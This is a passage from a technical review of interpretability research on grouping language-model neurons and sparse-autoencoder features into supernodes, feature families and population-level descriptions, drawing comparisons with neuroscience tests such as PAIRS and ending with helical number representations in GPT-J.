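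For the more direct capitals test, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The program produced a group for the right state or country on 97 of them. Of the other three, it missed features for the state or country in two, and the pruned graph contained none of those features in the third. Suppressing the intermediate group lowered the probability of the correct answer. Doubling the group's activations raised that probability, even on questions the model had answered wrongly.

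The language model may label a group "Texas" because of the prompt rather than the features. It has the original prompt as input while it describes and groups the features, and it can infer Texas from Dallas. It is instructed to take group names only from the descriptions, and the interventions show that the features it chose matter. But for these interventions, Patel and colleagues don't report swaps to a different capital or comparisons with random groups of the same size, so this is weaker evidence for the labels than the results of Birardi and Paulo.

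The low cost of annotation lets researchers search many graphs for interesting examples. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, had a stronger language model rate how interesting each graph was, and examined the top ten by hand. They found two worth showing. In one, Gemma completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph has groups for rivers although the passage never mentions water, and when Gemma continues, it writes "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may already be preparing for the river's name when it writes "Fork", though Patel and colleagues didn't test this by intervention.

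### What each method can miss

The three programs would treat some features differently because they use different evidence.

| Method | Prompts per grouping | Main evidence | Not used for grouping | Main choices left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ADAG* | Many | Influence from input tokens and on candidate answers | Intermediate steps, and texts from outside the task | Pruning cutoff, number of groups |
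| Birardi and Paulo | One, plus four or five probes | Where a feature is most active on the probes | Effects on the output | Roles, thresholds, list of function words |
| Patel and colleagues | One | Written descriptions of features | Layer, position and influences between features | Instructions, pruning cutoff |

Two units might both be active on "Dallas", with one raising the score of "Austin" and the other lowering it. *ADAG* would separate them. Probe prompting could put both in the "Dallas" group because it groups features only by when they are active. It also infers that a feature active just before a word promotes that word, so it could label a feature that suppresses "Austin" as "say Austin". The descriptions used by Patel and colleagues include promoted and suppressed tokens, but these come from the output vector alone and may miss effects through later layers.

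*ADAG* has trouble isolating the intermediate step that made the Dallas example famous. Many of its groups combine a city with its state, as in "Dallas Texas", "Oklahoma Tulsa" and "Los Angeles California", where people draw separate boxes. The profiles give the program little basis for separating the two, because a Dallas neuron and a Texas neuron both trace back to the token "Dallas" and both can raise "Austin". More groups might separate them, but Arora and colleagues chose the number by hand (64 for capitals and 20 for the medical prompts) and offer no rule for choosing it.

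When groups come from one prompt, a feature may change groups on the next. Birardi and Paulo measured this for features that appear in two graphs. On questions about states, 77% stayed in the same group and 16% moved to a sensible counterpart, such as from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". The other 7% moved to unrelated groups. On questions about books, 40% did, though some of these cases may come from errors in matching literary names. The fixed English word list also failed on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French function words.

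The instructions of Patel and colleagues strongly affect how fine the groups are. Without the third phase, the program produced 11.1 groups per graph instead of 8.3, but both detection scores changed by only about one percentage point, so they offer little help in choosing between the two versions. Patel and colleagues found a similar problem on addition, where groups scored well but their labels almost never named a step of the calculation.

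### Why there is no ranking yet

We can't tell from the published numbers which program is best. *ADAG* groups neurons in Llama, while the other two group features from different transcoders in Gemma. The tests also measure different things, so a detection score of 93%, a swap rate of 73% and a 0.1% rate of opposite pairs can't be compared.

Existing benchmarks mostly evaluate an earlier step, locating the circuit. As *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes, the benchmark MIB evaluates how well a method does this, using two measures derived from faithfulness. Two different groupings of the same units would get the same score on such measures.

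Birardi and Paulo didn't use the swaps to compare their groups with any other automatic grouping, and they say this is because there is no standard baseline. They offer the swap test for such comparisons, since it can in principle take groups from any source. But it needs groups that correspond to the city, the state and the capital, and a group such as "Dallas Texas" covers two of these at once. So a program could do badly on the test even if its groups describe the model well.

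Newer work hasn't compared the three methods directly, though *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) discusses all of them. It warns that groups made from written descriptions inherit any errors in those descriptions, and it cites earlier work in which such descriptions failed when tested by intervention.

Their own method selects features before anyone groups them. They edit a single fact in Gemma's weights, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and use the same transcoder to draw the graph before and after the edit. Features that become active are candidates for "Rome", and those that become inactive are candidates for "Paris". Because most of the graph changes in some way, they can also filter out changes no larger than those on prompts about unedited facts.

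Across 24 edits, activating the top 5% of the newly active features in the original model raised the new answer's logit by about 10, compared with 6 for the same number of features chosen by influence. The two methods suppressed the old answer about equally well without the filter, but influence did better with it. The transcoder represents the edited model less well on the edited fact, so some of the changes may come from the transcoder rather than the model's knowledge. Friedman and Song include the rules from probe prompting in their software to sort the selected features into supernodes. They expect supernodes to allow more precise interventions than the top 5% as a whole, but they haven't tested this yet.

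## Clustering features into families across many inputs

A feature family is a set of features that belong together on many inputs, whereas a supernode only has to make sense on one prompt. A researcher with a reliable list of families could reuse it instead of grouping the features in every graph from scratch. Researchers look for families by comparing the features' fixed vectors or by recording which features are active together on a large body of text.

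### Direction, co-activation and coverage

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's state by adding up one vector for each active feature. The direction of that vector, called the decoder direction, is the same on every input, and the feature's activation sets its length. Two features with similar directions change the state in similar ways. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(i, j) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (|dᵢ| |dⱼ|)

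Co-activation ignores direction and counts how often two features are active on the same text. If feature i is active on nᵢ texts, feature j on nⱼ, and both on nᵢⱼ, their Jaccard similarity is

J(i, j) = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ)

Another common choice is the phi coefficient, the correlation between the two features' on/off records. Unlike Jaccard similarity, it also accounts for the texts on which neither feature is active.

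In a hierarchy, a broad "parent" feature should be active wherever its narrow "child" is, but not the other way round. The usual test is coverage, the share of the child's texts on which the parent is also active:

coverage of c by p = n_pc / n_c

An "animal" feature might cover 100% of the texts that activate "cat", while "cat" covers only 5% of those that activate "animal".

Clustering by direction and clustering by co-activation can give different results for the same pair of features. Suppose a "Monday" feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and a "Tuesday" feature has (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, so clustering by direction would put them together. But if each is active only on its own word, they are never active on the same token, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.

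The size of the text window also affects how similar two features look. Suppose that out of 100 longer passages, the "Monday" feature is active somewhere in 15, the "Tuesday" feature in 14, and both in 12, because timetables and diaries mention several days. The Jaccard similarity is now 12/17, or 0.71. Features that are alternatives to each other can look unrelated when compared at single tokens but closely related when compared over a page.

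### From research topics to whole subject areas

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built families from co-activation. They studied embeddings, which are single vectors that stand for a whole text, for about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 abstracts on machine learning. Two features therefore count as active together if they are active on the same abstract. The method has five steps:

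1. Keep only features whose automatic labels predict their activations well.
2. For each pair, divide the number of abstracts they share by the number on which one of them is active. Drop values below 0.1.
3. Build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the features by the strongest available links without forming any loops.
4. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. Each family starts at a feature with no link pointing to it and includes everything below.
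5. Remove the parents and repeat, so that smaller and overlapping families appear. Discard near-duplicates.

The typical family had five to seven features. GPT-4o wrote one description for each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate its features. The median F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the dictionary. But only 23–41% of features belonged to a family whose description passed a stricter standard.

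In a true hierarchy, children should be active with their parent much more often than with each other. The typical ratio of parent-child to child-child co-activation was between 7 and 12 in astronomy and between 1.2 and 3.5 in machine learning, where the lower end indicates hardly any hierarchy. Children are also likely to be active with their parent somewhat more often by chance, because the parent is the most frequent member of the family.

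In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for structure at three scales. For the middle scale, they used 50,000 documents to record which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were active within the same 256 tokens. Spectral clustering into two groups separated features for code and mathematics from features for English prose. With three groups, the prose features split roughly into those for dialogue and short messages and those for scientific papers.

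They then clustered the same features by direction and compared the results. The two clusterings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they would have with shuffled labels. Of the five co-activation measures they tried, the phi coefficient gave clusters that best matched those based on direction. With so many features, even modest agreement can be many standard deviations from chance, so this result shows that the agreement is real, but not that it is strong. Groups with thousands of members are also much too broad to explain how a model answers a question.

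At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues searched for parallelograms formed by analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". They found mostly noise among the features. They found clearer parallelograms in the model's own activations for known word pairs, after removing irrelevant directions such as one for word length. At the largest scale, the cloud of features is stretched far more along some directions than others, especially in the middle layers.

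### The circles of days and months

Some clusters have a shape that can't be seen in any single feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a point on a circle needs two coordinates. An autoencoder with only two features for the circle would need both active on most inputs. Because training penalizes active features, the autoencoder will tend to learn many features spread around the circle and use only a few at a time. Neighboring features on the circle have similar directions, so clustering by direction should put them all in one cluster.

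Researchers sorted about 25,000 features from one layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, an open model with 65,536 features in the chosen layer, they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbors and cut links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. They treated each group of features still connected as a cluster, which gave about 2,700 clusters. They then rebuilt the model's states from one cluster's features at a time and plotted the results.

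In both models, one cluster placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 of the Mistral clusters by hand and found no other shapes as clear. The day cluster depends on the cutoff, although it appears over a fairly wide range. If the cutoff is too low, nearly all features merge, and if it is too high, each feature ends up in its own cluster.

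Features on opposite sides of a circle can point in very different directions, so clustering by similar direction may connect them only through the features in between. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups directions that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, which can join such features directly. The problem extends beyond circles, since *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that autoencoders tend to cover curved surfaces with many local, partly redundant features.

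To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the model's state to another day's position on the circle and set everything else at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole state. When they instead used the plane they had found by clustering features in layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was 2.0 above the old one's, compared with 2.6 for a circle fitted directly to these prompts. Two layers earlier, the clustered plane gave a lead of 2.3, while the fitted circle had no useful effect. Clustering had therefore found a plane that the model uses, without any reference to the task.

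The circle seems to represent the input and, later, the answer, but not to carry out the addition, so its role is narrower than it first seemed. Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by ordinary addition, yet it still has the same kind of circle at the word "August". Feucht and colleagues found no reliable circle in layer 18 at the last token, where the model combines the month and the number. A circle for the answer appears at that token only in layers 22–25. When they patched part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model often answered "February".

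*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) questions whether positions between the days on the circle represent times between them. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly toward Monday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighboring days are 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the model's state about as far. Steering halfway toward the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

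Steering around the circle of days in equal steps from an early layer barely changed the model's output near each day but changed it quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states. Part of this pattern comes from each day's name being a separate token, but a weaker version remained with those tokens removed from the output. A summary would therefore describe the family better as "seven alternatives in calendar order" than as "a continuous measure of time". The pattern also suggests that a feature for a single day can be a sensible unit.

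### How splitting and absorption distort a family

Feature splitting makes attribution graphs repetitive, and it also makes the size of a family hard to interpret. For example, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Clustering would find a family of three in the larger dictionary and a single feature in the smaller one, although the language model is the same.

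*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a sense of how common such redundancy is by counting the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variance in each cluster of more than three features. The median cluster had 2.2 features per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.7 in Mistral 7B. Both are clearly above the ratio for completely unrelated features, which would be about 1.25 because the count leaves out a fifth of the variance.

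Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases and the broad one stays off. Suppose the "animal" feature has the direction (1, 0), and whatever is specific to cats has the direction (0, 1). The autoencoder can represent a cat, (1, 1), in two ways:

| | Active features | Direction of "cat" | Cosine with "animal" | Coverage by "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
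| No absorption | "animal" and "cat" | (0, 1) | 0 | 100% |
| Full absorption | "cat" only | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0% |

Both versions rebuild the state exactly, but the second needs only one active feature. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a broad and a narrow feature of this kind, the sparsity penalty falls as absorption increases, provided the narrow concept sometimes occurs. Ordinary training therefore encourages absorption.

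In this example, absorption makes the "cat" and "animal" features look more similar in direction but reduces their overlap in coverage, even though cats are still animals. A program that builds families from co-activation would no longer identify "cat" as a child of "animal". The label "animal" also becomes wrong, because the parent feature now means "animals other than cats".

### Stitching dictionaries together and taking features apart

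In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether splitting is the only difference between dictionaries, which would make a larger dictionary a more detailed version of a smaller one. A canonical set of features would be unique, complete, and atomic (no feature could be broken down into simpler ones). The researchers used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

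Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a feature lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, the feature is novel, because it supplies missing information. If the error rises, the feature duplicates information the dictionary already represented. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classify features by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, a feature counts as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. For Gemma, a cutoff of 0.4 worked, so a feature whose highest similarity is 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma.

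Features that aren't novel must be swapped in, so Leask and colleagues link each one to every feature in the smaller dictionary that scores above the cutoff, then exchange whole connected groups. They added the novel features and then made these swaps, moving step by step from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288. Reconstruction improved on average at both stages.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding these 657 features to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than usual, about twice the increase in the larger one. A family can therefore be missing a feature because the dictionary never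 learned it. Even between dictionaries of equal size, about 6% of features fall below the similarity cutoff for a match.

In some of the swapped groups, a feature in the larger dictionary resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests that it combined them instead of splitting one of them. For example, a small dictionary with features for three colors and three shapes needs two active features to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a separate feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty, even though a "blue square" feature adds no new information.

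To separate features that combine several concepts, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-autoencoder on the decoder directions of another autoencoder instead of a language model's activations. It reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary from about four of 2,304 "meta-features". The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system combined mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

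As a check, GPT-4o-mini had to pick a feature from five options based on descriptions of its meta-features. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough. The meta-features also explain only 55% of the variance in the features' directions. But they closely resemble the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing them with those features made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the meta-features are more than an accident of the second round of training.

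These results are a problem for any method that puts each feature into only one family. A feature for Einstein belongs with scientists, with Germans and with words that begin with E, but such a method can place it in only one of these groups. The results also mean that training a bigger dictionary can't settle the right size for a family. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They studied only two language models, neither of them large.

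### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

Since ordinary training produces absorption, several research teams have changed the training instead of repairing the families afterward. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. If the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first 1,000 features have to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first 4,000, and then all of them. If an "animal" feature in the first group stayed off for cats, that group's error would rise, because its reconstruction can't use the "cat" feature in a later group. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that this encourages early features to be general and later ones to be specific, and that it reduces absorption.

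The nesting doesn't identify which general feature is the parent of which specific one. Researchers have usually inferred this from coverage, but *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that coverage can link unrelated features. One feature with no clear meaning was active on 20% of tokens and completely covered many unrelated features. Another responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but had perfect coverage of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was also weakly active on those words.

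They therefore add a condition about direction. They train a linear classifier to detect the texts that activate the child, and take its weights as the child's true direction, d*. The score for a parent and child is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

which is high only if both features point toward the child's concept. The political feature fails this test, while two features for particular kinds of time expression pass.

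The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns each child to a parent during training, allows the child to be active only when the parent is, and makes each level improve on the reconstruction from the levels above. It also periodically moves unused children to parents that need them. Cao and colleagues report many more coherent pairs than in earlier autoencoders, and results on splitting and absorption similar to those of the best earlier ones. The design guarantees coverage, so coverage is no longer evidence for a pair in a Tree SAE. Each child also has only one parent, so a feature for Einstein still couldn't be placed under several.

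### Changing a whole family at once

A family acts as one unit if changing all its members has the effect its label predicts on inputs not used to find the family. Most studies that cluster a whole dictionary don't test this. Engels and colleagues came closest with the plane from the Mistral day cluster, but they changed the model's position in that plane rather than the activations of the cluster's features.

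O'Neill and colleagues changed whole families of features in a search engine for scientific papers. They raised or lowered all of a family's features in a query's embedding, and a language model had to identify from the new results which topic had changed. It did about as well as when they changed single features. Lowering a family worked better than having a language model rewrite the query, but raising one didn't. They suggest that emphasizing a general topic doesn't require every specific subtopic. The experiment shows that families can be useful controls, but it didn't test how a language model computes its next token.

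Testing one member of a family at a time can mislead in two ways. Ablating one member may do little if the others compensate, so *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a chatbot's personas, steers along a feature's direction instead. But if steering one member is enough to produce the behavior, the experiment doesn't show that the family works together.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of groups built from co-activation. They linked features in neighboring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations across a prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens. Some of the remaining groups corresponded to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as "capital city". They then set the China group to zero and amplified the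 Nigeria group, which should change the model's answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja". The test prompts were worded differently from those used to find the groups.

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Deng and colleagues also report that whole groups capture concepts and relations more fully than single features do, and that ablating a group often leaves the model's performance in other contexts intact.

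These groups only partly fit this section's definition of a family. They come from a handful of prompts, and Deng and colleagues chose the country groups by looking at how ablation changed the output. For the other two tasks, no single group was enough, so they merged several. Because the links run between layers, a group may also consist largely of versions of one concept from successive layers. The method never got the model to switch to a verb's synonym, antonym or past tense.

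## Describing the population instead of its members

Neuron classes, supernodes and feature families are all made by grouping single units. Neuroscientists who record from many brain cells at once often describe the joint activity of the whole population instead. *Towards the neural population doctrine* (Saxena and Cunningham, 2019) describes a trend toward treating populations as the essential unit of computation. *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021) explains the concepts that go with this view.

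The basic concept is the neural state, the list of all the recorded neurons' activity levels at one moment. With 100 neurons, the state is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, and a computation is a path through that space. This view can reveal facts that are hard to see one neuron at a time. In the inferotemporal cortex, which helps recognize objects, the direction of the state vector identifies the object an animal is looking at, while its length predicts how well the animal will remember the object. The length depends on all the neurons, including those that respond most to other objects. Ebitz and Hayden doubt that someone studying single neurons would have added up the activity of all of them.

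### One table, read by rows or by columns

Suppose two units respond to four kinds of number like this:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large even number | 8 | 7 |
| Large odd number | 6 | 7 |
| Small even number | 4 | 3 |
| Small odd number | 2 | 3 |

Population methods compare the rows of a table that has one row per kind of input and one column per unit. Each row is the state of the population for that kind of input. Sorting units into classes instead means comparing columns, which are the response profiles of individual units.

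Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of units that varies most from row to row, then the one that varies most among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Here the first component is about 0.75 × unit 1 + 0.66 × unit 2, and it captures 95% of the variance, so a researcher could describe the two units with this one component and lose little. But the component mixes size and parity. It mainly separates large numbers from small ones, but it is also higher for even numbers than for odd numbers of similar size.

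Demixed PCA, which Kobak and colleagues published in 2016, looks for components that each follow one property. The researcher has to name the properties first. To study size, the method averages over odd and even numbers, so that both large rows become (7, 7) and both small rows become (3, 3). It then minimizes

error = ‖X_size − F D X‖²

where X is the original table with units as rows and each unit's mean subtracted, and X_size is the averaged version. D computes a score from the full activity, and F turns that score back into activity. In this example, the activity of unit 2 gives the size exactly, and unit 1 minus unit 2 shows whether the number is even.

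Representational similarity analysis keeps only the distances between rows. The two large rows are 2 apart, as are the two small ones, while the distance between a large and a small row ranges from 4.5 to 7.2. The researcher correlates these six distances with those that a hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis "only size matters" predicts a distance of 0 within each size and 1 between sizes, and its correlation with the data is 0.91. For "only parity matters", the correlation is −0.42. The difference between the two units still gives the parity perfectly, so a hypothesis can score poorly even when the information is present. Researchers don't have to match units one to one, so they can use the method to compare two brain regions or two models of different sizes.

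### What mixed responses make possible

Unit 1 responds to both size and parity, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares this property to the polysemanticity of neurons in language models. At the population level, mixed selectivity can be an advantage.

Two "pure" units, one active only for large numbers and the other only for even ones, place the four kinds of number at the corners of a square: large even at (1, 1), large odd at (1, 0), small even at (0, 1) and small odd at (0, 0). A linear readout applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activities, which divides the square with a straight line, and no straight line separates large even and small odd numbers from the other two kinds. Adding a third unit that is active only for large even numbers makes the separation possible, because the four points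 no longer lie in a plane. The readout "unit 1 + unit 2 − 2 × unit 3" is then 0 for large even and small odd numbers and 1 for the others. A third unit that added size and parity together wouldn't help, because its activity would already be a weighted sum of the first two.

The third unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity, as do the lookup features Haiku uses for addition, such as "_6 + _9". Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue in *Why neurons mix* that such responses let a simple readout produce a huge number of different outputs, many of which it could not produce from highly specialized neurons.

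The main evidence comes from a 2013 experiment in which Rigotti and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during a memory task. They showed that nonlinear mixing gives the population more dimensions than pure or linearly mixed responses do, as *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains. They measured dimensionality by counting the ways a linear classifier could learn to divide the conditions, and the count fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. Ebitz and Hayden note that noisier activity on those trials could also have made the classifiers fail.

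### Testing for separate classes

Sorting neurons makes most sense if their response profiles form separate clusters. If the profiles form a continuum, an algorithm can still divide them into groups, but the boundaries will come from the algorithm. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, designed tests to tell the two cases apart. The best known, PAIRS, uses the angles between neighboring neurons:

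1. Treat each neuron's response profile as a vector, and reduce it to a few principal components.
2. For each neuron, find the few others whose vectors point in the most similar directions, and average the angles to them.
3. Take the median of these averages over all neurons.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with random points from a Gaussian cloud, which has no clusters.

The result is

PAIRS = (θ_random − θ_data) / θ_random

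where each θ is a median angle. If neighbors are 15° apart in the data and 45° apart in the random cloud, the index is 0.67. An index near 0 means that the neurons are no more clustered than chance would make them.

The random cloud should have the same overall shape as the data. If all neurons respond strongly to one variable, the data form a long, thin cloud, and neighbors will be close in angle even without clusters. Some researchers rescale the data to have equal variance in every direction, as in *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards at time of choice*. Others use a version of the test called ePAIRS, which gives the random cloud the same elongation as the data.

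Raposo and colleagues recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions based on several senses. Task variables seemed to be spread randomly across the neurons, which showed no sign of falling into categories. They concluded that the brain can read the same network in different ways as the animal's needs change.

Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in another part of the rat brain, the orbitofrontal cortex (*Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*). They clustered the neurons without using any information about what the neurons should represent, and found distinct groups. Each group matched one variable in a simple model of choice, such as the rat's confidence in its decision. Neurons that send their output to the striatum, a deeper brain region, carried one variable, the combined value of an option. This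 link is stronger evidence for distinct groups than a clustering score, because the neurons' wiring was identified separately from their response profiles.

*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* also found clusters in primates. The PAIRS index for its 2,380 cells stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 as the number of neighbors per cell varied from 2 to 39. But an elongated cloud could have raised the index, and the paper's account of the test mentions no correction for one.

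*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 regions of the mouse cortex on one task, using recordings of almost 14,000 neurons. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the center of a screen. Posani and colleagues described each neuron by how strongly it responded to eight variables, including the side of the image, the mouse's choice and whisker movement. They divided each region's neurons into clusters, calculated a silhouette score, and compared it with scores for Gaussian clouds of the same elongation.

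Only the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary touch area were significantly more clustered than the random clouds. The sorted data from a prefrontal region seemed to show clear groups, but the region's score was no higher than for the random clouds. Even in the visual area, where the clusters were real, some of the same groups appeared in a random sample. Neat blocks in a heat map are therefore poor evidence that neurons fall into classes.

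The eight variables explained only about 16% of the average neuron's activity, so Posani and colleagues could have missed classes based on something else. Clusters did appear when they pooled neurons from regions that had no clusters of their own, because different regions specialize in different things. The study was published in *Nature* in 2026. Stefano Fusi, one of its senior authors, describes specialized neurons as exceptions to the rule in an announcement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*.

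Posani and colleagues also connect clusters to the shape of the population's activity. If neurons fall into k groups whose members respond identically, the table has at most k independent columns, and the population can't use more than k dimensions. They measured dimensionality by the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. The ratio is 1 if a single component has all the variance, and it equals the number of components if they share the variance equally. For the two units in the table above, it is 1.1. Across mouse regions, more clustering went with fewer dimensions (a correlation of −0.75). A summary that replaces hundreds of units with eight groups, each represented by one number, likewise can't describe a process that uses more than eight dimensions.

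### Language-model neurons remain untested

Nobody seems to have published a PAIRS test, or one like it, on a language model's neurons. It would be easier than in a brain, because Nikankin and colleagues' activation maps already form a table of prompts by neurons for each operator, without the noise of a biological recording. A good test would analyze layers separately as well as together, because neurons from different layers could form clusters when pooled even if those within each layer form a continuum.

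Related studies leave the question open. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) compared the neurons most closely associated with seven abilities and found clearly different sets, but left clustering to future work. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into 10, 15 or 20 modules. A "writing" module in the 10-module division became separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing in the 20-module division. The paper interprets this as a sign of a natural hierarchy, but an algorithm required to return 20 groups would produce 20 even if the neurons varied along a continuum.

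*Sharing Matters* (2024) sorted neurons into four types on each example and found that almost none kept the same type across all the examples of a task. Requiring the same type on every example is a very strict standard, but the result suggests caution about giving neurons permanent labels. The low silhouette scores for *ADAG*'s groups are hard to interpret without a matched random comparison, because Posani and colleagues show that the score depends on the shape of the cloud of data points.

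The best hint that neurons fall into real classes comes from the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama, because their periods of 2, 5 and 10 are distinct. Neurons with the same period could still form a continuum in where their peaks fall, and the same may be true of neurons that respond to a range of results.

### A shape may be a by-product

Describing the population avoids having to decide where to draw boundaries, but a pattern in the activity may play no part in producing the behavior. For example, many brain regions carry information about the value of an option, and Ebitz and Hayden argue that this information could be a side effect of the computations that lead to a choice.

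A simple shape can also come from a simple experiment. An essay in The Transmitter notes that activity in the motor cortex appears to have more dimensions when researchers record a wide range of movements than when animals only reach from point to point. Similarly, if a researcher changes one number in a language model's prompt and the model's average state changes smoothly with it, the averages have to trace a curve, whether or not later layers use it. To show that a shape matters, researchers need to move the model's state along it and predict how the output changes.

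### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for addition. They studied GPT-J (80.5% accuracy), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama3.1-8B (98.0%) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the detailed analysis is of GPT-J, because its MLP layers have a simpler form than Llama's.

They first ran GPT-J on each whole number from 0 to 360 and looked at the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves, showed strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers up to 99, the largest principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. A shape that goes around in circles while moving steadily in one direction is a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the formula

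h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here h(a) is the model's state at the token for the number a, and C is a matrix that places the nine values in the residual stream. The researchers chose the period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people count in base 10.

The formula places every number on four dials and a line. On the dial with period 10, 37 sits at 0.7 of a turn and 25 at 0.5. These add up to 1.2 turns, which is the same position as 0.2, so the sum ends in 2. On the dial with period 100, they sit at 0.37 and 0.25 of a turn, which add up to 0.62, so the sum ends in 62. The numbers 62 and 162 have the same position on every dial but different positions on the line.

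To fit C, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the states to 100 principal components and used linear regression. They tested the fit by activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the state at that number's token with the helix's value for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. For comparison, they patched in the real state, its first nine principal components, and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J.

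| Task | Real state | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

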